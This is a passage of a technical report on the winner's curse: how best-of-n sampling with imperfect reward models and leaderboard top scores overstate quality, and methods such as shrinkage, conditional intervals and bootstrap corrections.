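Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Suppose correct answers have normal scores with mean μc and standard deviation σc, and incorrect ones have mean μw and standard deviation σw. For large n, the two highest scores are roughly

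μc + σc√(2 ln n) and μw + σw√(2 ln n).

If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect answers have more variable scores, the incorrect maximum starts lower and grows faster. The two are equal when √(2 ln n) = (μc − μw)/(σw − σc), which gives

n* = exp((μc − μw)²/(2(σw − σc)²)).

With a mean gap of 1, n* is e², or about 7, when the spread gap is 0.5, about 260 when it is 0.3, and about 270,000 when it is 0.2. A small error in the estimated spreads can therefore change n* by orders of magnitude.

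Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough crossover scale, not the best n, and the two can be far apart. Suppose half of all answers are correct and σc = 1. In the first case, where σw = 1.5, direct numerical calculation gives a best n of 5, with 65% accuracy. Accuracy is still 64% at n* = 7 but falls to 45% by n = 100, below the 50% expected from choosing one answer at random. In the second case, where σw = 1.3, accuracy peaks at 71% with 15 answers and is down to 64% at n* = 260.

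The score at which an answer is most likely to be correct is a better guide to n in both cases. In the first case, this score is 1.8 above the mean incorrect score, and about one answer in 6 exceeds it. In the second, it is 2.4 above the mean, and about one answer in 19 exceeds it. The values 6 and 19 are close to the best n in each case, 5 and 15.

Even when selection eventually favors correct answers as n grows, the same competition limits how quickly the chance of failure falls. With a perfect checker, selection fails only if none of the n answers is correct, and the chance of that falls exponentially in n. If the scores come from an imperfect reward model and are normally distributed, the chance of failure falls at best like a power of n.

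### Stopping without knowing which answers are correct

The answers are unlabelled at the time of use, so Yano and colleagues estimate the two score distributions from the scores alone. As the answers to a question arrive, their rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of the correct answers. After at least 32 answers, it stops if the distribution with the lower mean is wider and the estimated n* is no more than the number drawn.

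They tested the rule on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers per pair. The problems covered school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming. The table gives accuracy for four of the six reward models with a budget of 8,192 answers. The columns on harmed problems cover the problems where selection eventually reduced accuracy.

| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, with rule | Harmed problems, no stopping | Harmed problems, with rule | Answers saved |
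|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule saves computing with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but it recovers only part of the loss on the harmed problems. For the first model, stopping at 32 answers would have given 15.8% accuracy on those problems, twice as much as the rule. The rule may often stop too late, because n* can be well above the best n. But stopping at 32 on every problem would give only 32.6% accuracy overall. Average accuracy was still rising at 8,192 answers for all four models, even though accuracy on the harmed problems had collapsed.

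The rule also relies on correct answers having a higher mean score than incorrect ones. In the cases Yano and colleagues checked, this was false for 11% of problems, although only 1.4% had the combination of means and spreads that would make the rule stop when it should continue. Another weakness is that the rule assumes normally distributed scores. For one of the Skywork models on competition mathematics, the scores of correct answers passed a goodness-of-fit test for normality on 45% of problems, and those of incorrect answers passed on only 23%.

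### Checking the top of the score range

If some true scores are available, a developer can check whether the highest-scoring answers are good. Gui and colleagues call this tail calibration. They take the average true value of the answers in the top percentiles by score and subtract the average true value of all answers. A negative result means strong selection does worse than choosing at random. The measure uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling a reward model doesn't change it.

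A reward model can have high overall ranking accuracy and still have this problem. In simulations where worse answers had noisier scores, drawing more candidates eventually reduced the true value of the selected answer, even in a case where the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Failures were rare on real data. In one experiment, four reward models scored 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, none showed a clear decline in accuracy as n grew. When they received only the answer, accuracy on competition problems fell for one model, Tulu-3 8B, from a peak at n = 4 to 6 points lower by n = 256. Follow-up tests suggested that the change in input format, and not just the missing question, may have caused this drop.

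Gui and colleagues then examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers per request. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in six of the 65 model-task combinations, all in Python programming. Accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 points by n = 32. With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and the much larger Nemotron-340B, selection lowered accuracy from the start, and at n = 32 it was 8 to 17 points below that of a single random answer.

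Next, they used half of the data to find combinations with a negative tail and choose a lower n for them, then measured the benefit on the other half. Tail calibration predicted very well where a lower n would help, but ordinary ranking accuracy did about as well. The advantage of tail calibration is that it shows which values of n are at risk, but data with 32 answers per request can't show what would happen with 1,000.

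### Changing how the winner is chosen

A developer can rely less on the top score instead of drawing fewer answers. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 all the answers are equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues simulated a proxy that was wrong only about the top 5% of answers. With the best λ, soft best-of-n gave a true value about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

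Pessimistic selection lowers the scores of answers unlike those the reward model can judge reliably. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. They subtract a multiple of the network's error from each answer's score, because the error is larger on unfamiliar answers.

Regularised best-of-n adds a penalty for some measurable property of the answer. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) compares penalties for differing from the model's other answers, being improbable and being short. It uses five proxy reward models and judges the results with a sixth.

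The table compares each method with ordinary best-of-n at the largest n tested. A win rate of 50% means the two methods do equally well.

| Method | Answers from | Tasks | n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower n where the tail is bad (Gui and colleagues) | Four language models | Mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming, following instructions | Up to 32 | +0.9 points on average, +9.2 in the six bad cases |
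| Soft best-of-n, using ranks (Gui and colleagues) | Same | Same | 32 | +0.7 points on average, +9.2 in the six bad cases |
| Pessimistic (Yu and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-3B | School mathematics, competition mathematics, hard reasoning | 1 to 512 | +9.6, +1.6 and +9.3 points |
| Penalty for unusual answers (Ichihara and colleagues) | Mistral 7B | General instructions, helpfulness, harmlessness | 128 | Win rate 49% to 62% |
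| Penalty for short answers (Ichihara and colleagues) | Same | Same | 128 | Win rate 50% to 55% |
| Penalty for improbable answers (Ichihara and colleagues) | Same | Same | 128 | Win rate 14% to 50% |

The large gains from pessimistic selection partly reflect how badly ordinary best-of-n did at n = 512. On school mathematics, ordinary best-of-n peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5%. Pessimistic selection peaked about 3 points higher, at 82.6%, and ended at 81.1%. On hard reasoning, ordinary best-of-n fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, and pessimistic selection fell from 18.5% to 11.0%.

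On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked even better, ending at 22.1% on hard reasoning. This suggests that the reward model was a poor guide there, which a developer could have discovered before selecting with it by checking it against true scores for a few hundred answers. Some of the benefit may also come from rejecting badly formatted answers. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model's top choice out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

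Regularised selection also helped most where the proxy was weakest. The 62% win rate came from a reward model whose scores had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the judge's. With that model, a random answer beat the best-of-128 winner 53% of the time. With the strongest proxy, the same penalty made almost no difference. The best penalty strength also varied greatly between proxies, and Ichihara and colleagues needed the judge's scores on 1,000 separate requests to choose it.

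Soft, pessimistic and regularised selection each add a setting to tune, usually with true scores. In the comparison by Gui and colleagues, soft selection did about as well as using a smaller n, which also takes less compute.

### A procedure for choosing n

A developer who can obtain some true scores can choose n as follows.

1. Collect a few hundred typical requests and generate a pool of answers to each, several times larger than the largest n under consideration. Score every answer with the reward model.
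2. Obtain true scores, starting with the highest-ranked answers. With a pool of 256 and n = 64, the winner is among the top 16 answers 99% of the time, so the rest hardly matter at that n. Smaller values of n need labels further down the ranking.
3. Calculate the winner's average true value for n = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The weights given earlier for comparing unequal pools let one pool serve every n.
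4. Repeat the calculation for each type of task, because an average over all tasks can hide a failure in one.
5. Using half of the requests, choose the smallest n beyond which further gains are too small to justify the cost. Measure the benefit on the other half, since the highest point on a noisy curve is itself a winner with an inflated score.

Drawing more than a few dozen answers often adds little, even without reward hacking. With normal scores, going from 16 to 32 answers raises the average top score by 0.30 standard deviations. If the reliability is 0.5, only half of that is an increase in true value.

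Small declines are hard to detect. Gui and colleagues used 500 problems with 256 answers to each, and their 95% intervals for the drop from the peak still extended 1.5 to 2.8 points on either side of the estimate. If the curve is flat within its margin of error, the smaller n is the better choice. The results apply only to values of n up to the pool size, and to the language model, reward model and input format tested.

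The clearest sign that n is too large is that the winner's true value falls as n increases while its proxy score keeps rising. An earlier warning is that answers in the top 1% of scores are worse than those just below them. A wider spread of scores among incorrect answers than among correct ones and noisy training data for the reward model are also reasons to test larger values of n before using them. Ichihara and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong and best-of-n got worse above n = 16.

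A developer who has no true scores can still read a sample of winners at several values of n. If the winners become longer, stranger or more elaborately formatted as n grows, but no more useful, the larger search is probably selecting answers that the reward model overrates.

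## Correcting the winner's score

We can estimate how good a search's winner is by scoring it again on fresh data, shrinking its score towards the typical score for such candidates, or working out what its score implies given that it won. These methods need different information and fail in different ways.

We can compare them using the earlier example of 20 prompt variants. Each variant is tested on its own 100 questions, so the noise in its score has a standard deviation of 4.6 points. Suppose the true accuracies are normal with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the winner then scores 80.2% but has a true accuracy of 73.1%, so its score is about 7 points too high.

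### Scoring the winner again

The simplest remedy is to test the winner on questions that played no part in choosing it. The noise in the new score is independent of the noise that helped the variant win, so the new score is right on average. This holds for any number of candidates and any noise distribution, as long as the new questions resemble those the prompt will be used on.

If new questions are available, retesting takes relatively few answers, because only the winner needs it. The search used 2,000 answers, and another 400 for the winner would give a score with a standard error of 2.3 points.

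If there are no new questions, the engineer has to split the existing ones. Choosing on 50 questions per variant lowers the winner's average true accuracy from 73.1% to 72.4%, because the choice is noisier. The winner's score on its other 50 questions is unbiased but has a standard error of 6.5 points. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2018), in *Inference on Winners*, point out that splitting also wastes information, since the first half of the winner's data also contains information about its true value. They develop methods that choose the winner on one part of the data and then use all of it, correcting for the choice.

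Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, give a formula for the cost of a noisier choice between two candidates. If their true values differ by Δ and the noise in the difference between their scores has standard deviation s, picking the higher score loses on average

Δ × Φ(−Δ/s).

Choosing the winner on half the data multiplies s by √2. If Δ equals s on the full data, the chance of picking the worse candidate rises from 16% to 24%. If Δ is 2.5 times s, the chance rises from 0.6% to 3.9%.

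Cross-fitting recovers some of the lost precision. The engineer chooses a variant on the first half of the questions and scores it on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. But this average describes winners chosen on half the data, so if the engineer deploys the variant that did best on all 100 questions, cross-fitting underestimates it by about 0.7 points on average in this example.

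A held-out test gives an unbiased score only if it wasn't used to choose the candidate. Suppose the engineer retests the top five variants on 100 fresh questions each and keeps the one with the best new score. If the five are equally good, that score is 5.3 points too high on average (κ₅ × 4.6). Retesting several finalists helps find a better winner, but an unbiased score for that winner requires a third set of questions. The same bias builds up if a team checks each week's winner on one held-out set and drops those that do badly.

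### Shrinking the score towards a prior mean

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction that needs no new data. When the noise and the true values are both normally distributed, the correction applies the regression formula to every candidate's score before the winner is chosen.

1. Choose a prior, meaning the mean and standard deviation τ that the candidates' true values would be expected to have before anyone sees the scores.
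2. Estimate the standard deviation σ of the noise in each score.
3. Multiply each score's distance from the prior mean by its reliability, τ²/(τ² + σ²).
4. Choose the candidate with the highest revised estimate, and report that estimate.

In the prompt example, the reliability is 0.3, so the revised estimate for a winner that scored 82% is 70 + 0.3 × 12, or 73.6%. The true accuracy varies around this estimate with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. A fresh test would need about 330 questions to be as precise. If the engineer runs a fresh test with 400 questions, the best estimate is an average of the revised estimate and the fresh score, with weights of 330 and 400.

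With unequal noise, shrinkage can change which option is chosen as well as the forecast, as in titotal's charity example. A comment on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* describes ten boxes of gold coins, each marked with an estimate of its contents. The first box is marked 50, and its estimate is exact. The other nine are marked 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, and the error in each is the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, so its variance is 66.5.

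The box marked 60 has the highest estimate but should hold only about 49.4 coins, so the exact box is a slightly better choice. The nine noisy estimates average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. The dice explain all but 5 of that variance, so only about 7% of it comes from real differences between the boxes. The corrected estimate therefore keeps 7% of the 11.4-coin gap between 60 and the average, which gives 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4. The commenter had actually given all nine noisy boxes 45 coins.

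If the prior is right, choosing the highest revised estimate does not bring the problem back. Another reader of that post objected that it should, because the revised figures are just a new batch of estimates. But the revised estimates are right on average for given scores, and the choice depends only on those scores, so it cannot introduce a bias. The original scores differ because they are unbiased for given true values, which the chooser never knows.

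### Whether Bayesians need to adjust for selection

The statistician Philip Dawid made this argument in general form in 1994. The scores determine who wins, so an analyst who has taken all of them into account learns nothing from hearing that a candidate won. The posterior distribution, which describes what the analyst should believe about a candidate's true value after seeing the data, is the same whether the analyst picked the candidate in advance or because it came top.

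*A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this with a simulation. Each run had ten candidates, whose true values had variance 1 and whose noise had variance 4, so each extra point of score should predict an extra 0.2 points of true value. In the simulation, the increase was 0.19 points for candidates picked at random and 0.20 for winners. A score of 4 therefore predicts a true value of about 0.8 in either case.

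The guarantee holds on average over the prior, but not for every set of true values. If all 20 prompt variants had a true accuracy of 70%, the winner's revised estimate would average 72.6%, which is still too high. If one variant were far better than the rest, its revised estimate would be too low. Analysts who want a method that works for any fixed set of true values therefore adjust for selection.

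Senn also shows how much the answer can depend on beliefs about how the candidates are related. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 drugs, each with a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5. The top-scoring drug scores 3 and the other 99 average 1. The table gives the estimated true value of the top-scoring drug if all 100 drugs belong to one chemical class, whose average is uncertain.

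| Share of the prior variance that lies within the class | Estimate for the best drug |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.01 |
| 25% | 1.67 |
| 50% | 2.00 |
| 75% | 2.19 |
| 100% (unrelated drugs) | 2.00 |

If the drugs in a class are nearly identical, the top score must be mostly luck. If they vary a lot, the good scores of the other 99 are evidence of a good class and can even raise the estimate for the top drug. Senn finds this dependence disturbing, because the share of the variance that lies within the class makes no difference when there is only one drug but can be crucial once there are two. With 100 drugs, the spread of the scores gives a reasonable estimate of the variance within the class, but with two or three it gives very little guidance.

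Dawid's argument also requires the analyst to use all the relevant scores. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) explain that if a company tests many different product changes and launches those that pass, the usual posterior for each launched change is correct. The posterior needs an adjustment if the company instead tests one change many times and analyses only the tests that passed. Suppose the change has no effect and a test passes if its result is above 2σ. The passing results average 2.37σ. An analyst with a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of σ who treated ten of them as ordinary results would estimate the effect at 2.15σ, with a posterior standard deviation of only 0.3σ.

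### Wrong priors and misjudged tails

In the prompt example, an engineer who assumed that true accuracies had a standard deviation of 6 points instead of 3 would estimate the winner's accuracy at 76.5% on average, more than 3 points too high. Assuming a standard deviation of 1.5 points would give 71.0%, about 2 points too low.

Analysts often estimate the prior from the scores themselves, as in the coin example. This method, called empirical Bayes, works poorly with few candidates. With 20 variants, about 18% of the time the scores would vary no more than noise alone predicts, even though the real differences have a standard deviation of 3 points. The method would then give every variant the same estimate. About one time in ten, it would put the reliability above 0.5 when the true value is 0.3.

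Andrews and colleagues found a more serious problem with the intervals. They simulated choosing the top third of neighbourhoods in each of the 50 largest US commuting zones, using estimates of how well children from poorer families do as adults. Empirical Bayes with a normal prior typically gave the smallest errors of the methods they compared. But its 95% intervals contained the chosen neighbourhoods' true average less than 1% of the time in the worst zone and just over 90% of the time in the best. Averaging over many neighbourhoods makes the interval narrow, so a small systematic error matters more.

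A normal prior can also shrink exceptional candidates too much if the true values have a heavy tail. Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, designed their hybrid method to prevent this. It replaces the prior variance τ² with a value that grows with the score itself:

(score² + τ²)/4, for a prior mean of 0.

The table shows the revised estimates when τ = σ, in units of σ.

| Score | Ordinary shrinkage | Hybrid shrinkage |
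|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

Leaving very high scores almost unchanged makes sense if a few product changes really have enormous effects. If the noise has the heavy tail instead, the highest scores are the least reliable, and the method barely corrects them. It also never subtracts more than σ from a score, while the highest score among 20 equally good candidates is inflated by 1.87σ on average. The method is therefore better for correcting the scores of separate experiments that passed a launch threshold than for correcting the winner of a large search.

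In simulations with a correct normal prior, ordinary shrinkage was unbiased and the hybrid method did worse. When the true effects had very heavy tails, ordinary shrinkage was worse than no correction, while the hybrid method beat the uncorrected estimate throughout. When launches depended on two correlated measures and the analysis used only one, the hybrid method had less bias than ordinary shrinkage but a larger mean squared error.

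Mudd and colleagues then tested the methods on 167 real experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. The average difference between the estimated effect and the repeat result was 0.128 percentage points without correction, 0.112 with ordinary shrinkage and 0.101 with the hybrid method, which is 21% lower than without correction. Because the repeat results are also noisy, the hybrid method probably reduced the error relative to the true effects by more than 21%.

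### Conditioning on the win

Andrews and colleagues' main method finds which true values for the winner would make its score unsurprising, given that it won. The method needs neither fresh data nor a prior, but the noise must be close to normal, with a known or well-estimated variance.

With independent noise, only the runner-up's score matters. Call the winner's score s and the runner-up's r. The candidate could win only by scoring above r, so its score follows a normal distribution with everything below r cut off. The estimate is the true value at which s would be the median of this cut-off distribution:

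P(score > s)/P(score > r) = ½.

The result is median-unbiased, meaning it is equally likely to be too high or too low. Replacing ½ with 0.025 and 0.975 gives the lower and upper ends of a 95% interval. The table shows how the correction depends on the winner's lead when every candidate's noise has standard deviation σ.

| Winner's lead | Amount to subtract from the score | 95% interval, relative to the score |
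|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.00σ | −2.0σ to +2.0σ |
| 2σ | 0.03σ | −2.4σ to +2.0σ |
| 1σ | 0.31σ | −3.9σ to +1.9σ |
| 0.5σ | 1.07σ | −7.5σ to +1.8σ |
| 0.2σ | 3.30σ | −18.5σ to +1.5σ |
| 0.1σ | 6.84σ | −36.9σ to +1.0σ |

The method gives almost the usual estimate and interval when the lead is large, but the interval becomes enormous when the lead is small. A candidate whose true value is far below r rarely wins, and when it does, it usually wins by very little. A narrow win is therefore compatible with a very low true value and gives little information about how low that value is.

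For small leads, the lower end of the interval lies about 3.7σ²/lead below the winner's score. Among 20 equally good candidates with normal noise, the lead is below 0.2σ about a third of the time. Small leads are common enough to make the interval's average length infinite, a result that *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) attributes to Kivaranovic and Leeb.

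Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a hybrid interval, which is unrelated to hybrid shrinkage, for many uses. They first build wide intervals that have a 99.5% chance of containing all the candidates' true values at once. They then repeat the conditional calculation, assuming that the winner's true value lies inside its wide interval, and adjust the confidence level to allow for the 0.5% risk that it does not. For 20 independent candidates, this keeps the hybrid interval within 3.7σ of the winning score. When the winner is far ahead, the interval extends at most 2.0025 standard errors either side of the winning score, instead of the usual 1.96.

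The trade-off is a weaker guarantee. The conditional interval is right 95% of the time for each candidate that might win. The hybrid interval is right at least 95% of the time on average over all possible winners, but it can do much worse for a candidate that seldom wins.

### Which fundraising letter was best

Andrews and colleagues applied these methods to a 2007 experiment by Dean Karlan and John List, in which a charity wrote to 50,083 previous donors. A third received a standard letter. The rest received one of 36 letters offering to match donations, which differed in the match rate, the maximum match and the amount requested. The best letter offered a one-for-one match up to $100,000 and asked for 25% more than the donor's largest past gift. It raised $1.52 per person, one cent more than the runner-up. The standard errors of the two figures were 35 and 46 cents.

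| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | $1.52 | $0.83 to $2.20 |
| Simultaneous intervals for all letters | None | $0.40 to $2.63 |
| Conditional | −$7.49 | −$47.66 to $1.42 |
| Hybrid | $0.20 | $0.19 to $1.47 |

Since a letter cannot raise a negative amount, Andrews and colleagues cut the conditional results off at zero, which gives an estimate of $0 and an interval from $0 to $1.42. The hybrid method gives a more useful interval, but its estimate of $0.20 is hard to believe, because the matching letters raised $0.92 per person on average and the standard letter $0.81. The estimate is just above the lower end of the first step's 99.5% interval, about $0.18, so that limit largely determined it. Shrinking the winner's score towards the average for the matching letters would have given an estimate between $0.92 and $1.52.

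The researchers also ran 10,000 simulations based on the charity's data. The uncorrected estimate was typically $0.61 too high and the hybrid estimate $0.18 too low. But the typical size of the error was about the same, $0.61 for the uncorrected estimate and $0.64 for the hybrid, because the hybrid estimate varied more. The hybrid interval contained the true value 97% of the time, compared with 92% for the uncorrected interval. The hybrid interval's median length was $2.56, compared with $1.88 for the uncorrected interval and $5.91 for the conditional one.

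### Ignoring candidates that could not have won

The Bonferroni correction, a standard protection against selection, divides the permitted 5% error equally among all the candidates. With 20 candidates and normal noise, it widens the winner's interval from ±1.96σ to ±3.02σ. Zrnic and Fithian's alternative, the zoom correction, divides almost all of the 5% among the candidates that had a realistic chance of winning.

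In the simpler version of their method, the lower end of the interval is a distance r below the winner's score, where r solves

0.05 = the sum over all candidates of T(max{r, (d − r)/3}).

d is the winner's lead over a candidate (zero for the winner itself), and T(x) is the probability that a candidate's noise exceeds x in either direction. A candidate far behind adds almost nothing to the sum. With four close rivals and 15 candidates trailing by 15σ, r is 2.58σ, the same as with only five candidates. If every rival is far behind, r falls to 1.96σ. The upper end uses (d + r)/3 instead and is never further from the score.

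The method works with any dependence between the candidates' errors and doesn't require normal noise, only a valid bound on how large each candidate's noise is likely to be. It has no setting to tune, and its intervals cannot become enormous in a close race. But it only ignores candidates that are far behind. With 20 candidates, the lower end of the interval is no better than Bonferroni unless at least one candidate trails by more than 12σ. In the prompt example, the lowest score is typically only about 4.5σ behind the winner, so the interval would be ±3.02σ, or about ±14 points. The zoom correction is more useful with large tests, where σ is small compared with the real differences.

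Another approach is to choose the winner partly at random, so that the data retain more information about it. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that this gives shorter intervals than existing methods and selects winners almost as good as the top scorers.

### Matching the correction to the decision

Berman and colleagues argue that the right correction depends on what the decision maker wants to know. They distinguish two biases in the winner's score. The bias relative to the selected treatment is the inflation discussed throughout this report. The bias relative to the truly best treatment is the winner's score minus the best candidate's true value. The two differ by the regret, which is the value lost by choosing the wrong candidate.

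The same split appeared earlier for three candidates worth −1, 0 and 1, where regret averaged 0.32. A correction that removes the bias against the selected candidate would there give a figure 0.32 below what the best candidate is worth, on average. (The inflation figures that Smith and Winkler first printed are close to the bias against the best candidate, which suggests how the simulation error may have arisen.)

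To forecast the results of the treatment they will deploy, someone should correct the winning score for its bias relative to that treatment's true effect. If they want to estimate how much the best available treatment could achieve, they should instead correct for the bias relative to the best treatment's true effect. They need no correction if they only have to choose between equally noisy options.

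Berman and colleagues compared the methods on simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants in total, repeating each setting 20,000 times. They measured the true gap between the treatments in standard deviations of individual outcomes. They also ran simulations based on experiments from Optimizely, a platform for testing web pages, with 2 to 10 treatments and a mixture of zero and small effects. The table gives the methods they recommend.

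| True gap | Least bias against the selected treatment | Least bias against the best treatment | Most reliable intervals | Least regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | Sample splitting | No difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Empirical likelihood or hybrid | No correction |
| 0.8 | No correction | No correction | No correction | No correction |
| Optimizely mixture | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting or shrinkage | Empirical likelihood | No correction |

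The bootstrap here estimates the bias by repeating the selection on resampled data. Empirical likelihood builds intervals without assuming a particular noise distribution, and Berman and colleagues' version widens them when the top treatments are too close to separate. With yes-or-no outcomes and small samples, the coverage of these intervals stayed near 95%, while sample splitting and the hybrid intervals fell below that. The theoretical guarantee assumes that the gap between the top treatments stays fixed as the sample grows, so it is weaker for near-ties. Berman and colleagues recommend shrinkage for the smallest mean squared error on the Optimizely mixture.

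These recommendations are hard to apply because they depend on the true gap, which the analyst doesn't know. The gap also has to be judged against the sample size, since a gap of 0.5 is 2.5 standard errors of the difference with 100 participants but only 1.1 with 20. An analyst who tries several corrections and reports the most flattering result is making another selection, so it is safer to choose the method before seeing the scores.

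| Situation | Method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh data are available | Score the winner again | Using the same data for another choice |
| No fresh data, but a large dataset | Sample splitting or cross-fitting | A worse choice, or an estimate for a different winner |
| Many comparable candidates or past results | Shrinkage | A wrong prior or a misjudged tail |
| Some scores are much noisier than others | Shrinkage before choosing | The same, and it can now change the choice |
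| No credible prior, and a clear lead | Conditional interval | Noise that is not close to normal |
| No credible prior, and a close race | Hybrid interval | Poor coverage for candidates that seldom win |
| Noise with unknown dependence | Zoom correction | Wide intervals unless many candidates are far behind |

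## Judging a published best score

Readers of a paper, press release or leaderboard usually can't retest the winner, so how well they can judge its score depends on what else the publisher has released. Leaderboard scores are often the easiest to judge, because many leaderboards publish every candidate's result on every task.

### Resampling a leaderboard's tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems from 12 open-source projects. In February 2026 its leaderboard had 173 entries, each a language model combined with software that lets it edit code. Two entries tied for first at 79.2%.

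A score of 79.2% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 points. If all 173 entries were equally good and had independent errors, the top score would be about 4.9 points too high on average (κ₁₇₃ × 1.8). But the entries vary a lot in quality and all attempt the same tasks, so the real inflation should be much smaller.

*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from the task-by-task results using a bootstrap, which treats the 500 tasks as if they were the whole population of tasks and draws simulated new tests from them.

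1. Draw 268 tasks at random from the 500, allowing repeats. Keep every entry's result on each task, which preserves the correlations between entries.
2. Rank the entries by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the entry that comes first, and subtract its score on the original 500 tasks from its score on the drawn ones.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a test of 268 tasks is noisier than one of 500.

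The third step uses the original score in place of the true value. The procedure gives a correction of 1.12 points for first place and a smaller one for second. Because two entries tied for those places, Xu and colleagues apply the average of the two corrections, 0.90 points, which lowers their score from 79.2% to 78.3%.

### Why an ordinary bootstrap fails at ties

An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks each time, which works badly when the top entries are equally good. Their original scores still differ by chance, and the bootstrap treats those differences as real. The entry that was lucky on the original tasks therefore needs less luck to get the top score in a resample, so the estimated inflation is too low.

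The regression formula shows how much too low. For any number of equally good entries with normal noise, the bootstrap finds on average a fraction

1/√(1 + m/N)

of the true inflation, where N is the number of tasks in the benchmark and m is the number in each resample. An ordinary bootstrap has m = N and finds 71%. Smaller resamples add more fresh noise, which matters more relative to the accidental differences. With 268 of 500 tasks the fraction is 81%, and it approaches 100% as m/N approaches zero.

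However, very small resamples also hide real differences between models. In an example from Xu and colleagues, two models have true accuracies of 50% and 60%. On 500 tasks the better one nearly always wins, so the average inflation is below 0.01 points, but the method subtracts 0.18 points with resamples of 268 tasks and 0.82 with resamples of 41. On SWE-bench Verified, smaller resamples would have raised the first-place correction from 1.12 points to as much as 1.91, so the published correction is at the low end of what the method can give.

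Xu and colleagues checked the method on 100 simulated benchmarks that resembled SWE-bench Verified but had known true accuracies. The table gives the error in the winner's score, in points.

| Correction | Average error | Typical (root-mean-square) error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Bootstrap with fewer tasks | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Shrinkage (empirical Bayes) | 1.10 | 1.75 |
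| Sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

The bootstrap with fewer tasks removes most of the bias, but a single corrected score is still typically wrong by about 1.5 points.

They also tested it on 14 real benchmarks by choosing the winner on half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half. The correction reduced the average size of the bias from 2.38 points to 0.73. It worked less well on very small tests. On the instruction-following part of LiveBench, where each half had 25 tasks, 3.2 of the original 7.8 points of bias remained.

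### How secure first place is

The same resamples show how easily the ranking could have been different. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of resamples, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. For each entry, Xu and colleagues find the range of ranks that covers the middle 80% of resamples, which is 1 to 6 for both leaders. They then go down the leaderboard and put entries in the same tier as long as all their ranges share at least one rank, which gives a top tier of 13 entries.

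The size of the top tier, 13 entries here, depends on the settings. With ranges that cover 95% of resamples, it grows to 24. If tasks from the same software project tend to be easy or hard together, it shrinks to four, although the first-place correction hardly changes. The benchmark therefore cannot reliably rank the 13 entries, though they may differ in quality.

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025. The median increase was 0.8 points, or four tasks, and seven of the increases were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a new record only when their lead is larger than the inflation. A one-point lead would meet that standard but could easily be luck. If two entries disagree on 50 of the 500 tasks, the noise in the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √50, or about seven tasks (1.4 points).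 However, the previous record was also a winning score, so comparing one record with the next cancels part of the inflation.

Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction to the first-place score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on LiveBench's 50 instruction-following tasks. Twelve of the 14 benchmarks had more than one model in the top tier. The inflation among closely matched models is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so reducing it to half a point on SWE-bench Verified would take about 2,500 tasks.

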